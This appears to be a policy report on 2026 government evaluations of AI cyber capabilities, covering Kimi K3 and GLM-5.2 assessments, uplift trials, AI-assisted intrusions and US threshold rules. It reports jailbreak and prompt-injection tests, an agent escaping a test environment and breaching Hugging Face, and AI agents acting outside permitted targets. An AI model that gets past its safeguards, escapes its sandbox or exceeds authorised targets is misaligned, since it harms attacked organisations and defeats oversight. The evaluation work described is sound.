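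Restricting access does make a model's successes more convincing, because a model that can't search the internet can't look up the answer. The new controls also haven't prevented the strongest models from performing well. AISI published the Zero Energy results two months after announcing the changes, and GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 runs.

A model tested under the new controls might score lower than an equally capable one that had open access in the spring, and an official comparing the two scores could mistake the change in testing for a difference in ability. AISI could estimate this effect by running a few models on the same tasks with and without wider access, under close monitoring. Without that comparison, a model's failure under the new controls is weaker evidence about what an attacker with an ordinary internet connection could do with it.

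## Preliminary and full assessments: Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

In July 2026, government evaluators published assessments of two Chinese open-weight models within a week of each other. CAISI finished testing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after the model came out, and posted a 21-page report on 17 July. On 23 July, CAISI and AISI jointly published a much shorter web page on Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. CAISI (2026) called its GLM-5.2 evaluation a "full assessment", while the two institutes labelled their Kimi K3 results preliminary.

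### How the two assessments differed

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from release to end of testing | 22 days | 7 days at most |
| Access to the model | CAISI ran the weights on its own servers | Weights not yet public |
| Tests behind the overall cyber score | ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and older benchmarks | ExploitBench only |
| Simulated network | None | The Last Ones, ten attempts |
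| Safeguards | Separate tests | Observed during the capability tests |
| American models used for comparison | Named | Unnamed |
| Check against the developer's own scores | Two benchmarks | None reported |

Most of these differences come from timing and access. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 using downloaded weights, not an online service run by Z.ai or another company. It warned that testing through such a service might give different results, especially on safeguards, because the host can change the model's settings or add filters.

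The institutes had to test a hosted copy of Kimi K3 because Moonshot had not yet released the weights, which it had promised by 27 July, four days after the assessment appeared. They said only that "the specifics" of the hosting had led them to run a selective set of tests. They may have worried that private test questions would pass through someone else's computers, but that can't have ruled out every private test, because they did run The Last Ones, which AISI built itself.

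CAISI also documented its work on GLM-5.2 much more thoroughly. It listed the software, token limits and hardware, and compared its results with Z.ai's claims on each subject. For Kimi K3, the institutes gave a token limit for the simulated network but no message or token limit for ExploitBench. An outside researcher could nearly repeat the public GLM-5.2 tests but would have to guess at parts of the Kimi K3 set-up.

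The full assessment was not better in every respect. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes no test on a simulated network, so readers had to consult AISI's separate results to learn whether the model could carry out a complete attack. The report also came out a month after GLM-5.2's weights became public, too late to affect the release. The institutes published their Kimi K3 results while Moonshot could still, at least in principle, change its release plans.

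### Kimi K3's results

The institutes gave rounded ExploitBench scores in their text. The decimal scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
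| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | none reported | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best |

Kimi K3's ExploitBench score is about what a model would get if it reached and triggered every flaw but went no further. Such a model would earn 5 of the 16 flags, or 31%, assuming all 16 applied to every flaw. Kimi K3 may have earned its flags differently, but it never finished an exploit, while the leading models finished about half of the exploits.

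Kimi K3's failure on all 41 flaws is fairly strong evidence that it rarely writes complete browser exploits under these conditions. If the 41 flaws were a random sample, a model that succeeded on 7% of such flaws would have about a 5% chance of failing on all of them. But the institutes don't report trying other software with Kimi K3, and a change of software was enough for GPT-5.5 to complete an exploit it had failed before.

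Kimi K3's one complete attack on the simulated network raised its average. If the average of 17 refers to steps completed, its ten attempts total about 170 steps. The successful attempt took 32, so the nine failures averaged about 15. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack in ten attempts. So apart from its one complete attack, Kimi K3 got about as far as Opus 4.6 on average.

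One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The model is almost certainly less reliable than the leaders, since a model with a true success rate of 60% would get one success or none in only about one of every 600 sets of ten attempts. But an attacker may not need a reliable model, because at a true rate of 10%, someone with ten separate chances would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. The later steps on this network are also harder than the early ones, as TechInformed explains, so a model that stops at step 17 has done less than half of the work.

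### Why the overall score was so uncertain

CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on the scale it uses to combine results from different benchmarks. Kimi K3's score had a wider confidence interval than other models' scores because it came only from ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The other models had taken more tests, covering more kinds of cyber skill. The institutes did not include results from The Last Ones in Kimi K3's score.

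The wider interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but it doesn't fully account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at other cyber skills than at writing exploits, because CAISI's method assumes that one ability score predicts performance on every task. If CAISI had judged GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench alone, for example, the model would have looked much weaker than it did with CTF-Archive included. Kimi K3's score could likewise be too low or too high.

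GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report but 24.4% in the joint one, and the institutes have published no explanation. CAISI gave a standard error of 0.9 points for the lower score. If the higher score has a similar error, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty, so a change in the set-up or scoring is more likely, though it may have been minor. The joint report's scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2 are therefore safer to compare than scores taken from different reports.

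### Which models Kimi K3 trailed

The institutes compared Kimi K3 with "the most recent frontier cyber-capable models" without naming them. The highest ExploitBench score in the GLM-5.2 report was Mythos Preview's 57.2%. Two weeks later, the unnamed models averaged 76.2%. A scoring change moved GLM-5.2's result by only three points, so it probably doesn't explain the 19-point difference. The comparison group most likely included newer and stronger models.

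Kimi K3 appears closer to slightly older models. In the GLM-5.2 report, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. Both might have scored a few points higher under the conditions of the joint test, as GLM-5.2 did. Kimi K3 would then be roughly 10 to 15 points behind two models that were already on sale to the public, compared with 44 points behind the unnamed leaders.

CAISI had judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, which gave officials an easier comparison. The institutes placed Kimi K3 between GLM-5.2 and the newest leading models, which is a wide range, and did not match it to any earlier model.

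### What the safeguard tests found

To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI first made 30 requests for help with attacks. Each clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because such requests can otherwise look like legitimate security work. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then repeated the requests with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to stop a model from refusing. Even the most effective jailbreak usually made the answers less detailed.

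The second test used ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages a model completed, up to 300, before it refused to continue. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with offensive work when the user doesn't state a malicious purpose, which an attacker could leave out.

The institutes reported that safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting exploits or offensive operations during the evaluation. This resembles the second GLM-5.2 result, but the institutes reported no separate test of Kimi K3 with openly malicious requests. Kimi K3 may refuse many such requests, as GLM-5.2 did.

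Neither result reveals much about what an attacker can do with a downloaded copy, since the attacker can remove the trained-in refusals. CAISI therefore described its GLM-5.2 results as a lower bound, covering only misuse through prompting. The results are more useful for interpreting the capability scores. Refusals can't explain a low exploit score from a model that doesn't refuse to write exploits, so Kimi K3's zero out of 41 probably reflects a lack of skill, a poor set-up or too small a budget.

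### "Significantly below" and "capable of"

UK AISI and CAISI put the comparison first. Their opening list of findings describes Kimi K3 as "significantly below" the newest leading models three times: overall, for exploits and for the simulated network. The list includes the average of 17 steps but not the complete attack. AISI's one-line summary on its website mentions only that Kimi K3 trails the leading American models.

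Near the end of the page, the institutes reported the complete attack and concluded that the model is "capable of autonomously attacking" the systems of small organisations with weak defences and known kinds of weakness, provided someone directs it to attack and gives it initial access to the network. They also repeated the usual cautions about The Last Ones, such as its lack of defenders.

Both statements are accurate, because the first is about relative capability and the second is about absolute capability. The second is close to what UK AISI concluded about Mythos Preview in April. It later wrote that the jump in capability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had prompted international warnings. Three months after those warnings, a model that would soon be free to download completed the same simulated attack, though less often.

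Further testing could also affect the two statements differently. More attempts could show that the complete attack was a rare, lucky success, but they can't undo it. A larger budget or better software could raise Kimi K3's other scores and narrow its gap with the leaders. The word "preliminary" therefore matters more to someone who wants reassurance than to someone who is already worried.

### How officials used the findings

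The assessment came out during an argument about Chinese AI. On 17 July David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called Kimi K3's performance "concerning" after the model topped a public ranking for web programming. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that Sacks warned the United States might lose the AI race and argued for a hands-off approach to regulation. Three days later, Uko's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026) described renewed discussion of banning Chinese models, partly on cybersecurity grounds.

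Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, then cited the joint assessment as part of the administration's case that American models were still ahead. According to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Sacks backed Lutnick, writing that the panic over Kimi had to stop and that the American lead was even larger if unreleased models were counted. He concluded from Kimi K3's weakness that the United States should regulate lightly, the same conclusion he had drawn from its strength about a week earlier.

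The assessment covered one subject with two main tests, so it gives only limited support to a claim about the AI race in general. It also does little to settle whether security concerns would justify a ban. That depends on what attackers could do with Kimi K3 and whether they could get the same help elsewhere. A ban on American companies using the model would also not stop criminals from downloading it.

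Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, emphasised the safeguards instead. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026) quoted the finding that the safeguards had not stopped Kimi K3 from attempting offensive operations. He also cited a report that the model had escaped from an outside researcher's test environment and reached the open internet. He asked how the department would prevent similar incidents. The letter doesn't mention that Kimi K3 scored far below the leading American models.

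### How the press used them

News outlets divided along similar lines. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) led with the comparison and presented it as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese models. TechInformed led with the completed network attack and explained that the test had no defenders. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026) contrasted the Commerce Department's claim of a U.S. lead with what it saw as a rapidly closing gap.

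The Decoder reported both findings and suggested a reason for Kimi K3's weak exploit scores. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training a model on the answers of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so Fable's answers would contain few examples of such help. A model trained on them might become good at ordinary programming without learning to write exploits.

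This is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Moonshot may have done less security training than its American rivals. GLM-5.2 also failed to complete any exploit, yet CAISI found that it lagged less in cyber than in overall capabilities. If The Decoder is right, though, evaluators can't safely infer a Chinese model's hacking ability from its general programming scores.

### Five reports in ten months

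The July assessments were the fourth and fifth in a series that CAISI began under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

| Published | Model | Main cyber tests | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 and two earlier models | Included Cybench and CVE-Bench | Best American model solved over 20% more cyber and software tasks |
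| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench and CVE-Bench | Below leading American models, including some older ones |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive | About eight months behind across all subjects |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench and CTF-Archive | Cyber capabilities similar to Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026, with AISI | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench and The Last Ones | "Significantly below" the newest leading models |

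The first report was the broadest, covering cost, security, censorship and popularity as well as capability. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

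By that standard, GLM-5.2's refusals were a clear improvement, although the tests may not be directly comparable. CAISI also tried to hijack agents running on GLM-5.2 by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, but none of the publicly known attacks worked. This resistance makes the model safer for ordinary users without making it less useful to an attacker.

The second report, on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, contains mixed results that its summary obscures. CAISI called the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Both models scored 40.0% on Cybench, far below GPT-5's 73.5%. But on CVE-Bench, which uses publicly catalogued software flaws, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5%, almost 14 points above V3.1 and about 15 below GPT-5. An official interested in that skill would probably have called the improvement substantial.

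In December, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It said the same of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. All five reports found the Chinese models behind the leading American models, though the newer Chinese models can do much more than the older ones.

The raw scores don't show how much more, because CAISI replaced its cyber tests as models outgrew them. Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3 came out about eight months apart, and CAISI's reports on them share no cyber benchmark. CAISI's combined scale can connect them through other models that took both sets of tests, but for Kimi K3 that connection depends entirely on ExploitBench. Running one of the old tests on each new model would give officials a more direct measure of progress, at least until the models reached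 the maximum score.

### The August update and the missing follow-up

The institutes updated the Kimi K3 page on 12 August without saying what they had changed. The main results appear to be the same, since news reports from July give the same figures for ExploitBench, code execution and The Last Ones. The page still has "preliminary" in its title and bases the overall score on one benchmark, so the update did not turn it into a fuller assessment. It also still describes the release of the weights as a future event, although the planned date had passed more than two weeks earlier.

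In July, AISI said it intended to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were available, which would have meant running its 70 short tasks as well as its simulated networks. Moonshot released the weights, but neither institute has published a fuller assessment. UK AISI's list of publications had none in late November.

AISI's pause in its highest-risk cyber tests may be part of the reason, since the incident that led to it began two days before the weights were due. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months in the job, and Khanna's letter cited reports that the center had been blocked from publishing assessments. Outside researchers can now download Kimi K3 and run ExploitBench on it, but they can't run AISI's private tasks.

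## Evidence from studies of people and from real attacks

Short tasks, exploit benchmarks and cyber ranges all test a model working alone, but uplift concerns what a person can do with the model. A person may get little from a capable model by asking for the wrong things, or may supply the one step a weaker model can't manage. Research on whether AI "helps" attackers often doesn't measure uplift. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), for example, compares how well AI agents attack and repair vulnerable software, and defines help as what the agents achieve by themselves, "not an improvement in human performance."

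### How a trial measures uplift

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers recruit people, group them by skill and assign them at random to work with the model or without it. Everyone attempts the same security tasks on identical machines with the same time limit. Random assignment tends to even out differences in talent and motivation, so if the people with the model do much better, the model is probably the reason.

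To measure marginal uplift, researchers would have to give the comparison group the older models that attackers already use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, AI alone and people using AI, and run such studies with government AI safety institutes where possible.

### The trial AISI commissioned

UK AISI lists human uplift studies among its methods, and it commissioned a cyber trial from RAND, a research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, May 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges that included three complete attack chains. Half could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

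On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical backgrounds. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The differences in speed were not statistically significant, and neither were most of the differences in completion.

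The models may still have had an effect, because a trial of this size could miss one that nearly doubled novices' success rate. Suppose half the participants were novices, which would put about 39 novices in each group, and 20% of them succeeded without AI and 38% with it. The standard error of the difference would be about 10 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from -2 to 38 points, so the difference would not be statistically significant.

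The harder chains are even less informative, because a trial can't detect uplift in completed attacks if almost nobody completes one. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, and Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think this early help gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on. A real attacker with months to learn might benefit more from it than a participant who had eight hours.

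Refusals also slowed people down. Half the people with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. Someone running an open-weight model with its refusals removed would not lose that time.

The trial was out of date by the time it appeared. In April 2026, members of the same team gave its challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands and work through a task by itself. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts required no real security knowledge, and the researchers did little except deal with processes that had hung. They published these findings four weeks after the trial's mostly insignificant results.

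Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now carry out such attacks. The simple prompts make that plausible, but no novices took part, so the conclusion is a prediction about uplift rather than a measurement of it. One model's task was also easier because it used progress that another had left behind. Still, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and CAISI later judged the downloadable GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability.

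### People working with an agent

A more recent trial did find a large effect. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by experience in penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, while the other could use no language model. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical simulated network, and experts scored the severity of each weakness the participant demonstrated from 1 to 8 points. The researchers also ran the AI agent once without a human.

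| Measure | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 1 |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 1 of 1 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would almost never happen by chance. These participants had an agent that could carry out the work, whereas those in the earlier trial had used their models as chatbots. That probably explains much of the difference between the two trials' results, although the participants and tasks differed too. AI didn't help everyone equally, and the highest score, 158, went to someone without it.

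Most people using the agent got from the public-facing part of the network to the internal part. The agent never did this by itself, although it scored higher than the average person using it, so comparing scores alone would miss what people added. People intervened 1,131 times, most often to tell the agent what to do next. This suggests that a person could also help a model past the point where it stalls on a cyber range.

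A single failed run is limited evidence on that point, because an agent that could get inside 65% of the time would fail any one run 35% of the time. The comparison between the two groups of people is much stronger evidence, but it shows uplift over having no AI. The marginal uplift over an older agent could be much smaller.

Hacking competitions offer larger samples but weaker comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that in the NeuroGrid competition, 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. But the organisers did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so the teams that used it may have been more skilled or committed to begin with.

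*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied 41 people using AI at another event. Poor prompts and missing context often limited them more than the model's reasoning did. Uplift could therefore grow as people learn to use a model, even if the model doesn't change.

AI can help defenders in the same way. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) found that 58 people got better at spotting phishing emails and network intrusions when they worked with a model. The three researchers work for CSIRO, an Australian government research agency. Of these studies, only this one and the RAND trial have government backing, and only the RAND trial is about attackers.

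### Why trials are slow and soon out of date

A biology trial shows how much effort studies of people can take. METR (2026) describes an eight-week laboratory study of 153 novices that cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. AI companies released four new leading models while the study was running.

Some benchmarks cost about as much to create as a trial, but evaluators can rerun them on the next model for a few thousand dollars. To repeat a trial, researchers have to find new participants. METR thinks the shortage of people who can organise trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

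Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies. Several problems they described would affect a cyber trial:

- Researchers can't recruit criminals or foreign spies, so they use students and professionals, whose skills and motives differ.
- A company may change its model during the study. One researcher planning a cyber trial saw more refusals from what was supposedly the same model.
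- People in the comparison group may secretly use AI, which makes the measured uplift too small.

A trial also has to limit participants to a few kinds of attack. One of the researchers told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift for one kind doesn't rule out uplift for the others.

METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether the faster tests used for each release are still a good guide. It adds that this works only when a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. With an open-weight model, the results could arrive months too late to act on.

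### The espionage campaign of 2025

Evidence from real attacks avoids some of these problems, because the attackers and victims are real. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented case. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and attributed them to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

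People chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks. They also approved the most important steps, such as exploiting a flaw or using stolen passwords. Claude did most of the work in between. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit. The person's share of the time was roughly 1% to 14%.

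Anthropic could see this because the attackers were using its service. Requests arrived at several per second, faster than a person could have made them. Far more data went into the model than text came out, which suggested that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining them to someone. This is good evidence of how the group used Claude, but Anthropic could see much less of what the attackers did elsewhere, and it published no evidence for the link to the Chinese state.

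The 80–90% figure doesn't measure uplift either. If people did 10–20% of the work and would otherwise have done all of it by hand, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because hackers already had automated tools for some of this work. Claude also reported stolen passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results.

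The group was well resourced and relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. It could probably have broken into some of these organisations without AI, so the case is better evidence that AI saved labour than that it gave the group new abilities. Anthropic suggested that less experienced groups could now do the same, but this was a prediction.

The group got into real organisations about seven months before any model completed The Last Ones. An evaluator who had treated failure on that range as proof that a model couldn't contribute to a serious intrusion would have been wrong.

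### Later cases

In May 2026, Google reported that a criminal group had a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the flaw let an attacker bypass two-factor login in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but their own errors probably interfered. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that Google may have prevented the attack by discovering the plan.

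Google has inferred, with high confidence, that the exploit was developed with AI, though SiliconANGLE calls this the first confirmed case of its kind. If Google is right, this case is closer to evidence of a new ability than the espionage campaign was. The evidence would be stronger still if the criminals were known to be unable to write the exploit themselves.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations that the company had disrupted since the previous December. CyberScoop, a security news site, lists three of them: a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, and break-ins by affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters. It also reports Anthropic's conclusion that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals.

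These cases can't establish such a broad claim. Some students are already very good hackers, so undergraduates writing exploits aren't necessarily novices who have gained new abilities. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO quotes the company as saying that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found.

A larger set of cases gives a better idea of ordinary misuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had found through automated checks and investigations and banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of these accounts, or about 560, had used AI to help write offensive tools such as malware. Many attackers evidently find the model useful, but the figures don't show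 how many could have written the same tools without it, or how many of the tools worked.

No human attacker directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the incident shows little about uplift. It is still strong evidence of what models with reduced safeguards can do to real systems. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* describes how the agents used previously unknown flaws to get past network restrictions and also compromised OpenAI's research systems.

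### Why a lack of cases proves little

A documented case can confirm that attackers used AI, and sometimes that it saved them a lot of work. It is much harder to conclude anything from a lack of cases. Anthropic can report only the misuse of Claude that it detects. The 832 banned accounts could belong to most of the attackers on its service or to a small fraction of them. A developer usually can't see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

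Victims may not know whether the attacker used AI either. A stolen password works the same way whether a person or a model stole it, so even a company that investigates a break-in carefully may find no sign of AI.

Attackers may also have little reason to use a model's most advanced skills. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, security practitioner Sanabria (2026) argues that opportunistic criminals still succeed by exploiting flaws that are years old, so they don't need AI to find new ones. Sanabria had seen no rise in zero-day attacks by September, but expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it can handle a whole attack. Until then, the number of zero-day attacks could stay steady even if models are very good at producing them.

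The NCSC is in a better position than any single AI company, because British organisations report incidents to it and it belongs to an intelligence agency. But outsiders can't check its secret evidence, and its recent public warnings, such as its December response to the Zero Energy result, are mostly predictions.

### From test scores to expected harm

Researchers have tried to connect these kinds of evidence with risk models, which estimate how much extra harm to expect from a model with a given test score. Such a model might multiply four quantities:

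expected harm per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per successful attack

AI could raise any of the four quantities. In 2025, researchers applied this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack, using scores on Cybench and another benchmark, BountyBench. They divided each attack into steps and asked experts how a given score would change each quantity. They also collected estimates from language models acting as experts. They then drew values at random from the estimated ranges many thousands of times to produce a range for the total. The results suggested uplift, but they depend on the experts' judgement of what a benchmark score means for a real attacker.

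Uncertainty grows when the model multiplies its estimates. Suppose experts are 90% sure that each of the four quantities lies between a third of their best guess and three times it. If their errors are independent and the ranges have a bell shape on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the total runs from a ninth of the best guess to nine times it. For a best guess of £100 million a year, that is about £11 million to £900 million. The range is wider if the experts tend to be wrong in the same direction on all four.

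Experts can be wrong in the same direction. METR reports that AI helped novices in the biology trial less than most specialists and experienced forecasters had expected. AISI's staff, by contrast, underestimated AI on Zero Energy, which they expected to remain unbeaten for much longer. Estimates from language models may not correct such errors, since the models were trained on much of the same material that the experts learned from.

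Expected harm could also keep rising after models reach a benchmark's maximum score, and a risk model based on that score would not show the increase.

Evaluators can also look for the steps that now take attackers the most time or skill, and test whether AI reduces the time or skill needed. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on such bottlenecks, where a little uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. This approach requires fewer guesses than an estimate in pounds, but it can't be used to predict how many more attacks there will be.

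## Who sets the thresholds, and whether the public can see them

A risk model can estimate how much harm to expect from an AI model, but someone still has to decide how much is acceptable. The bodies that run the tests usually leave that decision to others. In the United States, President Trump gave the decision to national security agencies, which work from classified tests. The European Union leaves it largely to developers. The most detailed public thresholds are those that AI companies wrote for themselves.

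### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Federal Register published the order's full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The process covers only cyber capability, so a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

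The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can use it to ask whether a model still in development qualifies, and to give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days. The company and the government can also jointly choose "trusted partners", who get the model early and use it to strengthen important networks.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the company gives the model to other trusted partners, which could be well before the public gets it. Breaking Defense (2026) and other outlets instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that offered one week would still be within the order's terms.

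Even the full period is too short to gather some kinds of evidence. The RAND trial of human uplift ran from September to January, and CAISI took 22 days to test GLM-5.2 in an evaluation that didn't include a simulated network. Evaluators who must reach a verdict in this window have to rely mostly on automated tests and expert opinion.

A company whose model qualifies doesn't have to add safeguards or delay its release. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing of new models. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The label therefore identifies models the government wants defenders to have, as well as models it worries about.

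Developers can't opt out of NSA testing for a model that the agency can buy or download. The NSA must run its benchmarking process whether or not they join the framework, which is why Breaking Defense argues that they can't opt out of its oversight. But the order gives the agency no power to demand an unreleased model, so it still needs the company's consent to test one before release.

### The unpublished framework

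The White House said it completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, published Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

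Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people who heard about it at White House meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in a review, and the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it.

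The government also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release. This should make the results more accurate, because a later version of Mythos Preview completed an industrial range that an earlier version had failed only a month before.

The framework excludes open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, as saying it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". A Chinese company has little reason to volunteer for an American security review. But the exclusion also applies to American open-weight models, whose developers might have agreed to one. A review before release is most valuable for open-weight models, because their developers can't recall them afterwards.

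Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to the British institute because many of the strongest models it tests come from American companies.

### How voluntary is it?

Conner's earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argued that the system is "voluntary" in name only. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported in July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

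These events give companies a strong reason to cooperate, whatever the order says about licensing. They reveal much less about what threshold the government uses. Both decisions came weeks before the agencies' deadline for setting one, so officials may have acted without a threshold. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects that a president can restrict a model without published rules, mandatory disclosure or clear access to the courts.

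### What CAISI still does

The order doesn't name CAISI. It directs the three lead agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST. Daniel Remler, who annotated the order for the national security think tank CNAS (2026), calls it a "mystery" that CAISI is not at least a joint leader, given its experience.

The center also lost some of its public role, at least temporarily. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the order. On 30 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter in which he raised the matter with two senior White House officials.

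CAISI nevertheless published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. Both are Chinese open-weight models, which the new framework doesn't cover, so the pause may have applied only to American models or may have ended by then. CAISI's agreements with developers let it test models before release, but it has published no separate assessment of a new American model since the order. The public can see American models' scores in the July reports only because CAISI compared the Chinese models with them.

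### How the European code treats cyber offence

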